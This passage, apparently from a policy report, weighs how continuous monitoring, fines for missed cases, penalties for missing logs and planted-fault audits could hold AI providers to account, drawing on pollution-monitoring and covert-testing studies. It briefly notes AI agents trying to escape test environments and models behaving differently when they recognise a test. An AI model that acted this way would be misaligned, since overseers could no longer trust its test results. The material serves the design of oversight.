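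The experiment doesn't show which part of the market produced the effect, because it introduced trading, automatic fines and a cap on total mass together, and the regulator tightened the cap along the way. The 20–30% estimate also comes from the monitors that determined what plants had to pay, so it would be too high if plants in the market tampered with their monitors more often than plants outside it. Gaps in the data are a smaller worry, since Greenstone, Pande and colleagues calculated that plants in the market would have had to pollute much more on unrecorded days to change the result meaningfully.

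### When the readings and the satellite disagree

China has required certain power plants to run continuous monitors since 2007. In July 2014 it cut the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants in most regions from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In heavily polluted and populous "key regions", it cut the limit to 50. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the plants' own readings against sulphur dioxide data from a NASA satellite.

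They had readings from 256 plants in four provinces, but a satellite can't separate neighbouring chimneys, so they made the comparison for 35 relatively isolated plants. Outside the key regions, reported concentrations fell by 32.5% after the deadline and the satellite measure by 20.8%. When the researchers kept only the most isolated plants, both fell by about 27%. In the key regions, reported concentrations fell by 51% and the satellite measure didn't fall at all. (These are changes in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls, so the 51% is really about 40%.)

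The key regions supplied only about a fifth of the observations, so the estimate is imprecise. But if the satellite had picked up the same share of the reported fall there as elsewhere, it would have shown a drop of about a third. Some plants may have falsified readings, and others may have moved production to boilers without monitors. Karplus and colleagues also found that plants in key regions often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. Historically, the penalties for falsifying data had been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

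Still, many operators admitted violations. By their plants' own readings, compliance in the key regions fell to around 50% after the deadline.

A second Chinese study, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022), examines stations that measure a city's air rather than chimney emissions. Local officials used to collect the readings and pass them to the central government, which judged the officials partly on the results. From 2012 the government had the stations send their data directly, in real time, and computers compared neighbouring stations for inconsistencies. The study looks for a jump in the reported figures on the exact date of the change at 654 stations. Switching on a data link doesn't change the air, so a jump that day suggests that earlier figures were false.

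Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35%. Satellite readings didn't change. The PM10 instruments hadn't changed either, so the data improved because local officials no longer controlled them. In a more detailed earlier version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found statistically significant under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities they could examine individually. Nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. Officials had mostly falsified the readings for PM10, which had determined a city's pollution score more than 90% of the time.

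### Days when nobody measures

People who know when a monitor is on can cheat without falsifying its readings. Many US air quality stations measure particulates only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these stations on monitored and unmonitored days.

Zou found that the air around stations that measured pollution one day in six was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% in months after a county's pollution had exceeded the annual standard. There was no gap around stations that measured every day, and it disappeared when one-in-six-day stations shut down. Local governments, which face the penalties for dirty air, seem to have contributed to the gap. They were about 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy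 on monitored days.

An average gap of 1.6% is small, and daily measurement costs about twice as much per station ($41,000 a year against $21,000, in 1993 EPA figures). Stations that measured one day in three showed no significant gap, so a regulator may not need to pay for daily measurement. Unannounced days might also work, although the EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because random days are harder to administer.

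Some monitors also stop when pollution is expected to be high. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou) tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors shut down more often when local governments forecast bad air. It found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

### Four conditions

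Taken together, the studies suggest that continuous measurement changes behaviour when four conditions hold:

- The instrument measures the harm, or something very close to it. A kilogram of soot counts the same whatever procedures the plant has written down.
- The people it judges can't easily alter or interrupt the reading. Chinese cities reported 35% more pollution once they lost control of the data.
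- Somebody outside can check it with a different instrument. Without the satellite, the reported fall in China's key regions would have looked like the policy's greatest success.
- A worse reading costs more. In Surat, monitors without this did nothing.

No single study tests all four, so it is unclear whether a programme with only three would get most of the benefit. AI monitoring probably lacks the fourth most often, since none of the AI rules described earlier makes a company pay more when its system does more harm.

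### AI systems with something to count

The X-ray system comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. Suppose the regulator charges the provider €500 for every confirmed collapsed lung that the system ranked as routine. When the new scanner raises the number of missed cases from 40 to 80 a month, the provider's monthly bill rises from €20,000 to €40,000. The provider can see from the bill that something is wrong, without relying on a well-connected analyst, and each month of delay costs it another €20,000.

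The provider should pay rather than the hospital, because the hospital's radiologists decide which cases count. If their employer had to pay, they would have a reason to leave small collapsed lungs out of their reports. An outside radiologist could reread a random sample of images as the cross-check, much as technicians rechecked chimney readings in the Gujarat auditor experiment.

Charging for each missed case also limits the effect of chance. Even if nothing changes, the number of missed cases will typically vary by about six from month to month. This moves the bill by €3,000, but the variations roughly even out over a year. With a pass mark of 45, the regulator would sometimes fine a provider for bad luck, and a provider that usually missed 35 would gain nothing by improving.

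Other uses of AI vary widely in how well they fit:

| Use | What a regulator could count | Outside source for the count | Suitable for a charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting X-rays | Confirmed urgent cases ranked as routine | Radiologists' findings | Yes |
| Driving cars | Injuries in crashes | Police, hospitals and insurers | Yes |
| Cancer screening | Cancers diagnosed after an all-clear | Later medical records | Yes, but the bill may come years late |
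| Screening job applicants | Good applicants wrongly rejected | None, unless someone reassesses them | No |
| AI agents that operate software | Confirmed break-ins or data leaks | Victims, if they notice | Only in part |
| Frontier models and catastrophic risk | Nothing until the catastrophe | None | No |

The last two rows matter most for the companies that the frontier laws cover. Hugging Face served as an outside cross-check on OpenAI's agents, but only because it was the victim and had good security. A regulator could, and probably should, charge for each confirmed intrusion, but intrusions that victims didn't notice would go uncharged. For catastrophic risk, there will be nothing to charge for until it is too late for a charge to help. Companies could instead report near misses, such as agents' attempts to escape a test environment. But charging for near misses would again reward companies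 for not looking, and nobody outside the company could correct the reported number.

### A penalty for missing logs

None of the AI rules compared earlier sets a value for a period without logs. The American missing-data rule would be easy to adapt. Suppose the X-ray provider loses a month of rankings for the new scanner. The radiologists' findings survive and show that 60 of the scanner's images had a collapsed lung, but not how the system ranked them. The provider's bill then depends on what the regulator assumes about those rankings.

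| Rule for the 60 missing cases | Missed cases charged | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| None missing (logs complete) | 80 | €40,000 |
| Ignore them | 28 | €14,000 |
| Assume the system caught 80%, as it used to | 40 | €20,000 |
| Count all 60 as missed | 88 | €44,000 |

If the regulator ignores the missing cases, the provider saves €26,000 a month by losing the logs. Assuming that the system worked as usual in those cases looks reasonable but still halves the bill. Only the harshest rule makes it cheaper to keep honest logs than to lose them, and in this case it overcharges the provider by just €4,000.

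The harshest rule would be unfair to a provider that lost two hours of logs in a power cut, so the regulator should fill short gaps with the average of the periods before and after, as happens with power stations. Longer gaps can also have innocent causes. When Surat's market reopened after the Covid lockdown, 37 plants faced breaches because the rule had assigned them high emissions where data was missing, although many weren't operating. The regulator gave them extra permits to cover the difference. That seems right, but every exception encourages more requests, so a drafter should list the acceptable excuses in advance and require the company to prove them.

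The same idea works without a price. A regulator could treat any session in which an AI agent ran without a complete log as a reportable incident until the company shows that nothing went wrong. A company would then have a good reason to keep its logging running during a rushed test.

### Gaming the measure

The usual objection to tying consequences to a monitor's readings is Goodhart's law, that pressure on a measure makes it unreliable, and the Chinese and American studies support it. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, studied 37 Chinese cities where a day counted as a "blue sky day" if its pollution index was 100 or lower. The official data showed a suspicious break at exactly 100, which grew after 2003, when a national award began to depend on the number of blue sky days.

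Part of the temptation to fake readings comes from the cutoff. A city at 101 gained a blue sky day by lowering its reading by one point, while a city at 140 gained nothing by getting down to 110. If the cost rises steadily with the reading, no point is worth faking more than any other. That weakens the temptation near the cutoff but doesn't remove it, because a plant still saves money on every ton it hides.

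Using outside operators doesn't fully solve the problem either. China now assigns firms to run cities' monitoring stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) describes a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs contracts with its assigned firm. If the drop exists only in the readings, the city is in effect buying lower readings. Pressure can also move to other kinds of reporting. *E vs G*, a 2025 conference paper, links the automation of China's air monitoring to companies manipulating their reported earnings.

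With AI, a provider can often game a measure without falsifying anything. The X-ray provider could bring its bill to zero by having the system rank every image as urgent, because no collapsed lung would then be ranked as routine. But the queue would be unsorted, and patients would wait about as long as if the hospital had no system. It would be better to charge for the time that patients with a collapsed lung spent waiting. At ten minutes for an urgent image and six hours for a routine one, the 200 patients waited about 270 hours in total before the scanner change and 500 after it. If the system marked everything urgent and the radiologists worked at the same speed, those patients would wait nearly 1,100 hours, and the provider's bill would rise.

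Waiting time also has the advantage that the hospital records it with its own time stamps, which the provider can't lose. But it depends on how many radiologists are on duty, and a provider would reasonably object to paying for a hospital's staff shortage. A charge tied to collapsed lungs alone might also lead the provider to neglect other urgent findings, such as misplaced breathing tubes. Each correction for problems like these makes the measure fairer and harder to game, but also more complicated, and at some point the parties will spend more effort arguing about the formula than improving the system.

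For hiring tools and frontier models, where the measure is poor and the company controls most of the data, a charge would probably do more to corrupt the records than to reduce harm. A drafter can still avoid the mistake in the Indian rules by giving logs legal force, so that an inspector who finds a serious failure in them can order a repair or impose a penalty without witnessing the failure. The penalty for falsifying or deleting a log should also be higher than the penalty for the worst failure it could have revealed.

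## Testing whether a monitoring programme works

Even if the law lets an inspector act on anything in a company's logs, the worst failures may never have been logged. To measure how much a monitoring programme misses, the inspector needs failures that the monitoring team doesn't know about or that someone else noticed first.

Suppose the X-ray provider now sells its triage tool to 50 hospitals, and an inspector tests a year of its monitoring. She is an outsider with full access, for the reasons given in "What an independent check adds", and works through five steps in order.

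### Step 1: compare the systems in use with those monitored

The provider's monitoring data cover 43 hospitals, but its invoices list 50. The inspector starts from the invoices because the monitoring team doesn't manage them, and the team's own list would leave out any hospital it had forgotten. She also phones a few hospitals to ask which scanners and software version they use.

Three of the seven missing hospitals have replaced their scanners, and the monitoring software can't read the new image format. Two run an old version of the tool, and two signed up after someone last updated the list. If the programme finds 80% of failures at the hospitals it covers and none at the others, and failures are equally common at all 50, it finds 69% overall. The true figure is probably lower, because replacing a scanner is the sort of change that causes failures.

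Airports have had the same problem. US security checkpoints use software that adds pictures of guns and explosives to the X-ray images of real bags, to test whether the operator notices them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14% of airports sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) no results from these tests in fiscal 2013. Officials blamed new machines whose software didn't work with the pictures and old machines that couldn't upload results automatically. TSA had no regular process for checking whether every airport had reported.

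### Step 2: insert known faults

The inspector next plants 30 faults in a copy of the data that the monitoring team receives, so no real patient's place in the queue changes. For one fault, she takes a month of records from a single scanner and changes half of the "urgent" rankings for confirmed collapsed lungs to "routine". For another, she deletes every fourth log entry from one hospital. The team doesn't know which records she has altered. One manager outside the team holds a sealed list of the faults and steps in if anyone is about to take a working scanner out of use. A fault counts as found only if the team reports it before a deadline, which she sets using the delay calculation in "Choosing what to measure and how fast a failure must be found".

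The team finds 24 of the 30, a detection rate of 80%. With so few faults, the result fits true detection rates from about 61% to 92% (the 95% interval). If the law required 90%, the inspector would struggle to prove a breach, because a programme with a true detection rate of 90% would still miss six or more of 30 faults about 7% of the time. If she planted 300 faults and the team found 240, the interval would narrow to between 75% and 84%.

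The 80% also depends on which faults she chose. The team found all 18 faults that affected a whole hospital, but only 6 of the 12 that affected one scanner. At the same detection rates, a test with 6 hospital-wide faults and 24 single-scanner faults would be expected to give a score of about 60%. She should therefore choose the mix before the test, based on what is known about real failures, and publish the score for each kind.

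### Covert tests in a crime laboratory and at airports

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, has slipped made-up cases into its analysts' ordinary work since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. For a drink-driving case, the quality staff buy blood with a known alcohol level, invent a driver, fill in the police form and send the kit through the police property room.

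By the end of 2018, the laboratory's quality staff had submitted 973 blind tests disguised as real cases. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised 51 of those as tests. Most of the 51 were seized-drug cases, where analysts recognised 31 of 284 tests, but firearms examiners recognised a similar share, 3 of 25. Analysts spotted some toxicology tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. A fingerprint analyst noticed prints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold one. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. The quality staff also use the guesses to learn what to fix.

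All 901 cases counted as satisfactory, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the quality staff attributed every unexpected result to their own mistakes in preparing samples, and a fingerprint case could pass without a print if the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques. The tests were more useful for finding flaws in the laboratory's procedures. After a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, the laboratory added a third check. An ordinary proficiency test would probably have missed the oversight, because analysts know they are being tested and the test covers little beyond the analysis itself. Hundl and colleagues also cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors, of both kinds, on disguised samples than on declared ones.

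Covert tests can stop being secret without anyone admitting it. The TSA's local staff used to send people through checkpoints with prohibited items and record whether screeners stopped them. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than in the local tests. According to GAO, officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after the agency told airport managers about it and kept the contractor on for another six months.

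The scores are classified, but a separate set of undercover tests gives some idea of how bad performance could be. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had failed to stop the testers 95% of the time. The lesson for the X-ray provider is that its own staff can plant faults for practice, but somebody else should plant the ones used to measure performance.

### Step 3: look back from failures that others found

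Hospitals, patients and one lawyer told the provider about 30 separate failures during the year. For each one, the inspector compares dates to check whether monitoring had already flagged it, because a ticket opened after the complaint shouldn't count. The idea comes from the restatement studies in "Getting companies to report the weaknesses they find". Monitoring had already flagged 12 of the 30, or 40%.

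The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done something similar on a national scale. It reviewed 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, identifying harm whether or not anyone had complained, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events and that the office couldn't tell for another 16%, so the true share missed is between 49% and 65%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

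Hospitals were no more likely to record serious harm than temporary harm. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. An AI provider could make the same mistake if its staff count only software errors as failures, and put a patient's six-hour wait with a collapsed lung down to a busy night.

These results are still better than those from 2012, when HHS OIG reported that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. The office could see the improvement only because it repeated the look-back, which is a good reason for inspectors to keep the same method from year to year.

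### Estimating the failures nobody found

Monitoring found 40 confirmed failures in the year, and complaints revealed 30. Twelve were on both lists, so the provider knows of 58 in total. The inspector can estimate how many failures were on neither list.

If complaints are a fair sample of all failures, then monitoring's 40% share of that sample should hold for all failures too. The 40 failures that monitoring found are therefore 40% of the total, and the total is 100. The general formula is:

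estimated total = (found by monitoring × found by complaints) ÷ found by both

Here it gives 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, so about 42 failures went unnoticed. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 matches. The 95% interval for 12 out of 30 is about 23% to 59%, which would put the total between about 67 and 176.

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a failure which leads to a complaint is no more and no less likely than any other to show up in monitoring. This is often false, because obvious failures tend to attract the attention of both. Suppose there were really 140 failures, of which 40 were obvious and 100 subtle:

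| Kind of failure | Real number | Found by monitoring | Found by complaints | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The sources are independent within each row, but not overall. The inspector sees only the last three figures in the bottom row, so she still estimates 100 failures and a detection rate of 40%, when monitoring found 29% of the failures. If the same failures tend to turn up in both sources, the estimated detection rate is too high.

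The method can also underestimate the detection rate. If monitoring catches a failure in its first week and the provider repairs it before anyone complains, the overlap between monitoring and complaints shrinks. Suppose quick repairs prevented complaints about six failures. Without those repairs, complaints would have found 36 failures, 18 of them also found by monitoring, giving an estimated total of 80 and a detection rate of 50%. Poor matching also reduces the recorded overlap. A hospital may complain of "a slow list on Tuesday night" while the monitoring team writes "drift, scanner 3", and the inspector may not realise that both describe the same failure.

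For the X-ray tool, the first bias is probably larger, since the provider isn't known for quick repairs. The inspector can reduce it by making a separate estimate for each kind of failure, if she has enough matches. A third source, such as a radiologist's review of randomly chosen old cases, would help her check whether the first two sources overlap too much.

### 80% or 40%

The planted faults suggest that monitoring finds 80% of failures, and the look-back suggests 40%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

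Part of the gap comes from the seven hospitals the team did not monitor. They accounted for six of the 30 complaints, but the inspector had planted faults only in data the team received. Without those six, monitoring had flagged 12 of 24 failures, or 50%. Nearly all of the 24 affected a single scanner. The team had also found half of the planted single-scanner faults, which matches the look-back. The inspector's test was too easy because 18 of the 30 planted faults affected a whole hospital, and real failures rarely did.

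Real cases will rarely work out this neatly, partly because planted faults can be easier to find than real ones even when they look alike. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) shows this for software. It compared eight fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software to make it crash, on 16 test programs over more than 733,000 hours of processor time. The fuzzers found artificial bugs faster than natural ones. The artificial bugs still gave useful information about each fuzzer's strengths and weaknesses, so planted faults may be better for comparing two monitoring programmes than for measuring either one on its own.

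Test makers can also have a reason to keep tests easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on the commercial tests firearms examiners take are usually 1% or less, and that the president of the main testing company has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. One 2023 test included three bullets from a different gun, and examiners wrongly matched them to the gun in question 19% of the time. Scurich and Albright argue that neither score shows the error rate in real cases, because nobody has shown that the test items are as hard as casework. If AI providers could choose which company plants their test faults, that company would face the same pressure.

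Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a planted fault has to look like ordinary work to the model as well as to the staff.

Until the two results agree, the inspector should publish both and put more weight on the 40%, since it comes from real failures. The 12 failures that monitoring missed at hospitals it covered are the best material for next year's planted faults. If monitoring had instead found 40% of the planted faults and 80% of the failures in the look-back, her planted faults might have been unrealistically hard to detect, or people might complain only about failures so obvious that any monitor would catch them.

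### Step 4: trace alarms to decisions

The monitoring software raised 240 alarms in the year. The inspector picks 60 at random from its log, because the ticketing system leaves out any alarm for which nobody opened a ticket. Of those 60, staff had closed 50 as false and confirmed 10 as real. She asks a radiologist to recheck some of the 50, then traces each of the 10 confirmed alarms to find out who saw it, when, and what changed.

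Of the 10 failures sampled, seven reached someone with the authority to act, and four led to a change. If that share holds for all 40 failures that monitoring found, the programme got about 16 corrected out of an estimated 100. Because the sample is small, the real number could be between about 5 and 30, even if the total of 100 is right. Still, 16% is far below the 80% detection rate that the provider would like to advertise.

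Hospitals in the inspector general's study lost findings at the same point. They had recorded 94 of the harm events, and the office had enough information about 48 of those to trace what happened next. According to Fierce Healthcare, the hospitals investigated 17 of these 48, and 11 investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. Some of the others may not have needed an investigation, because the cause was obvious and staff had dealt with it at once. That does not excuse the failures to report events externally. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities but reported only 5.

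Inspectors' own findings can also go unresolved. Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspection office submitted nine security weaknesses from its covert tests to a formal process for fixing them. The process had resolved none of them by the end of that period, according to Defense Daily's report on a later GAO review. The HHS inspector general recommended that hospital surveyors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for harm, and HHS OIG lists that recommendation as closed without action since November 2025. The X-ray inspector should therefore begin next year's visit by checking what happened to her findings from this year.

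### Step 5: check when the thresholds were set

Finally, the inspector compares the dates when alarm thresholds were set or changed with the dates of the data. In January the monitoring team decided to raise an alarm whenever the tool caught 12 or fewer of the 20 collapsed lungs in a hospital's monthly sample. In May the tool caught 11 at one hospital. On 3 June somebody changed the threshold to 10, and the May report, published a week later, showed no alarm.

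The team may have had a good reason to change the threshold in June. If all 43 hospitals check 20 cases a month, the January threshold produces about 17 alarms a year even when nothing is wrong. But the team could have worked this out in January, and nobody wrote down a reason in June. The inspector reruns the whole year with the January threshold, lists the alarms that reappear, and checks whether any match complaints.

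She also looks for changes in how staff score the results. When TSA employees replaced a contractor as examiners for the screeners' annual tests in 2010, pass rates dipped, and officials told GAO that the new examiners had marked less flexibly. Pass rates rose in 2015 after the agency introduced practice runs, among other changes. The screeners may have been equally good throughout. A provider could similarly raise its reported sensitivity by no longer counting very small collapsed lungs.

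### When the inspector's feed becomes a control

Suzuki (2026) argues in *When Monitoring Becomes Control* that an auditor who monitors a company continuously can become part of the controls the audit is supposed to assess.

Auditors traditionally multiply three risks: the chance that an error arises (inherent risk), the chance that the company's controls miss it (control risk), and the chance that the auditor misses it as well (detection risk). If these are 50%, 40% and 20%, the chance that an error arises and goes undetected is 4%. Under this method, auditors treat the first two risks as facts about the company and adjust only the third, by doing more or less work.

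A live feed can affect all three. It gives the auditor more evidence, which lowers detection risk. Its alerts may also prompt staff to repair a weak control, and managers who know that someone is watching may take fewer chances. Suzuki describes the state of the controls, k, with an equation:

k(next period) = F × k(now) + G × m + chance

F is how far the controls stay as they were, m is the monitoring, and G is the effect of monitoring on the controls. If G is zero, the auditor only observes the controls. Otherwise, control risk can depend on the auditor's own past monitoring. Suzuki proves that, in this model, it does so exactly when monitoring can affect, immediately or over time, the parts of the controls that matter for control risk.

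The practical danger is counting one improvement twice. Suppose the feed's alerts lead staff to repair their controls, which halves control risk and brings the 4% down to 2%. An auditor who sees fewer errors and credits the drop to both better controls and better evidence will halve two of the three numbers and report 1% instead of 2%.

The same could happen with the X-ray tool. If the regulator's feed warns the provider whenever sensitivity drops, the regulator deserves part of the credit for the provider's quick repairs. Patients benefit either way, but an inspector who praises the provider's monitoring because of those repairs is partly assessing her own office's work. She can avoid this by counting only the planted faults that the provider found before the regulator's warning arrived, and by leaving the annual test to people who don't run the feed. Suzuki's paper is theoretical and uses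 illustrations instead of data, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### What the procedure costs

For a provider of this size, the five steps might take 30 to 40 working days a year, more than half of them for designing and planting faults. This is only a guess, but there are real figures from Houston, which aims for disguised tests to make up 5% of its casework. Hundl and colleagues conclude that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples. Almost all of an AI provider's spending would be on staff, because the faults it plants are mostly altered copies of data.

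*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of logging, monitoring and similar systems as medium in both cost and disruption. It rates audits of the models themselves as high in both, because they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it seems right that an experienced IT auditor could do most of the work of auditing a monitoring system with some help from an AI specialist.

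A small hospital that uses the tool can do a simpler version in about a week. Comparing its list of scanners with the provider's monthly report takes an afternoon. It can then check whether anyone received a warning about its last ten delayed cases of collapsed lung. If it has no list of such cases, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* sets out a method for finding harm in medical records. Tracing the last five alarms takes perhaps another day.

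The hospital could also alter a few rankings in a copy of the monthly results and see whether the person who reviews them notices. Five planted faults are enough to reveal a bad programme, but finding all five doesn't prove that a programme is good, because a reviewer who notices only 55% of faults would still find all five about one time in twenty. Twenty hospitals that use the same tool could plant five each and pool the results. A hospital with time for only one test should do the look-back, since it uses real failures instead of invented ones.

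### Records that look reassuring

Inspectors and hospitals will often receive the records in the left-hand column first, because they are the easiest to produce.

| Record | What it leaves unproved | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data for every month | Whether the data cover every hospital | A match between invoices and monitored systems |
| 240 alarms in a year | Whether the alarms were real, and how many failures raised none | Confirmed failures, matched with complaints to estimate the total |
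| 99.9% uptime | Whether the rankings were right | Sensitivity for each scanner, checked against radiologists' findings |
| Twelve completed monthly reviews | Whether a review ever changed anything | A random sample of alarms, each traced to a dated decision |
| Every alarm closed within five days | Whether staff closed real failures as false alarms | A radiologist's recheck of alarms closed as false |
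| No month below the alarm threshold | Whether somebody moved the threshold | The dated change log, and a rerun with the original threshold |
| No serious incidents | Whether anybody looked for them | An outside review of a random sample of patient records |
| 95% of planted faults found | Whether real failures are as easy to find | The share of complaints that monitoring had already flagged |
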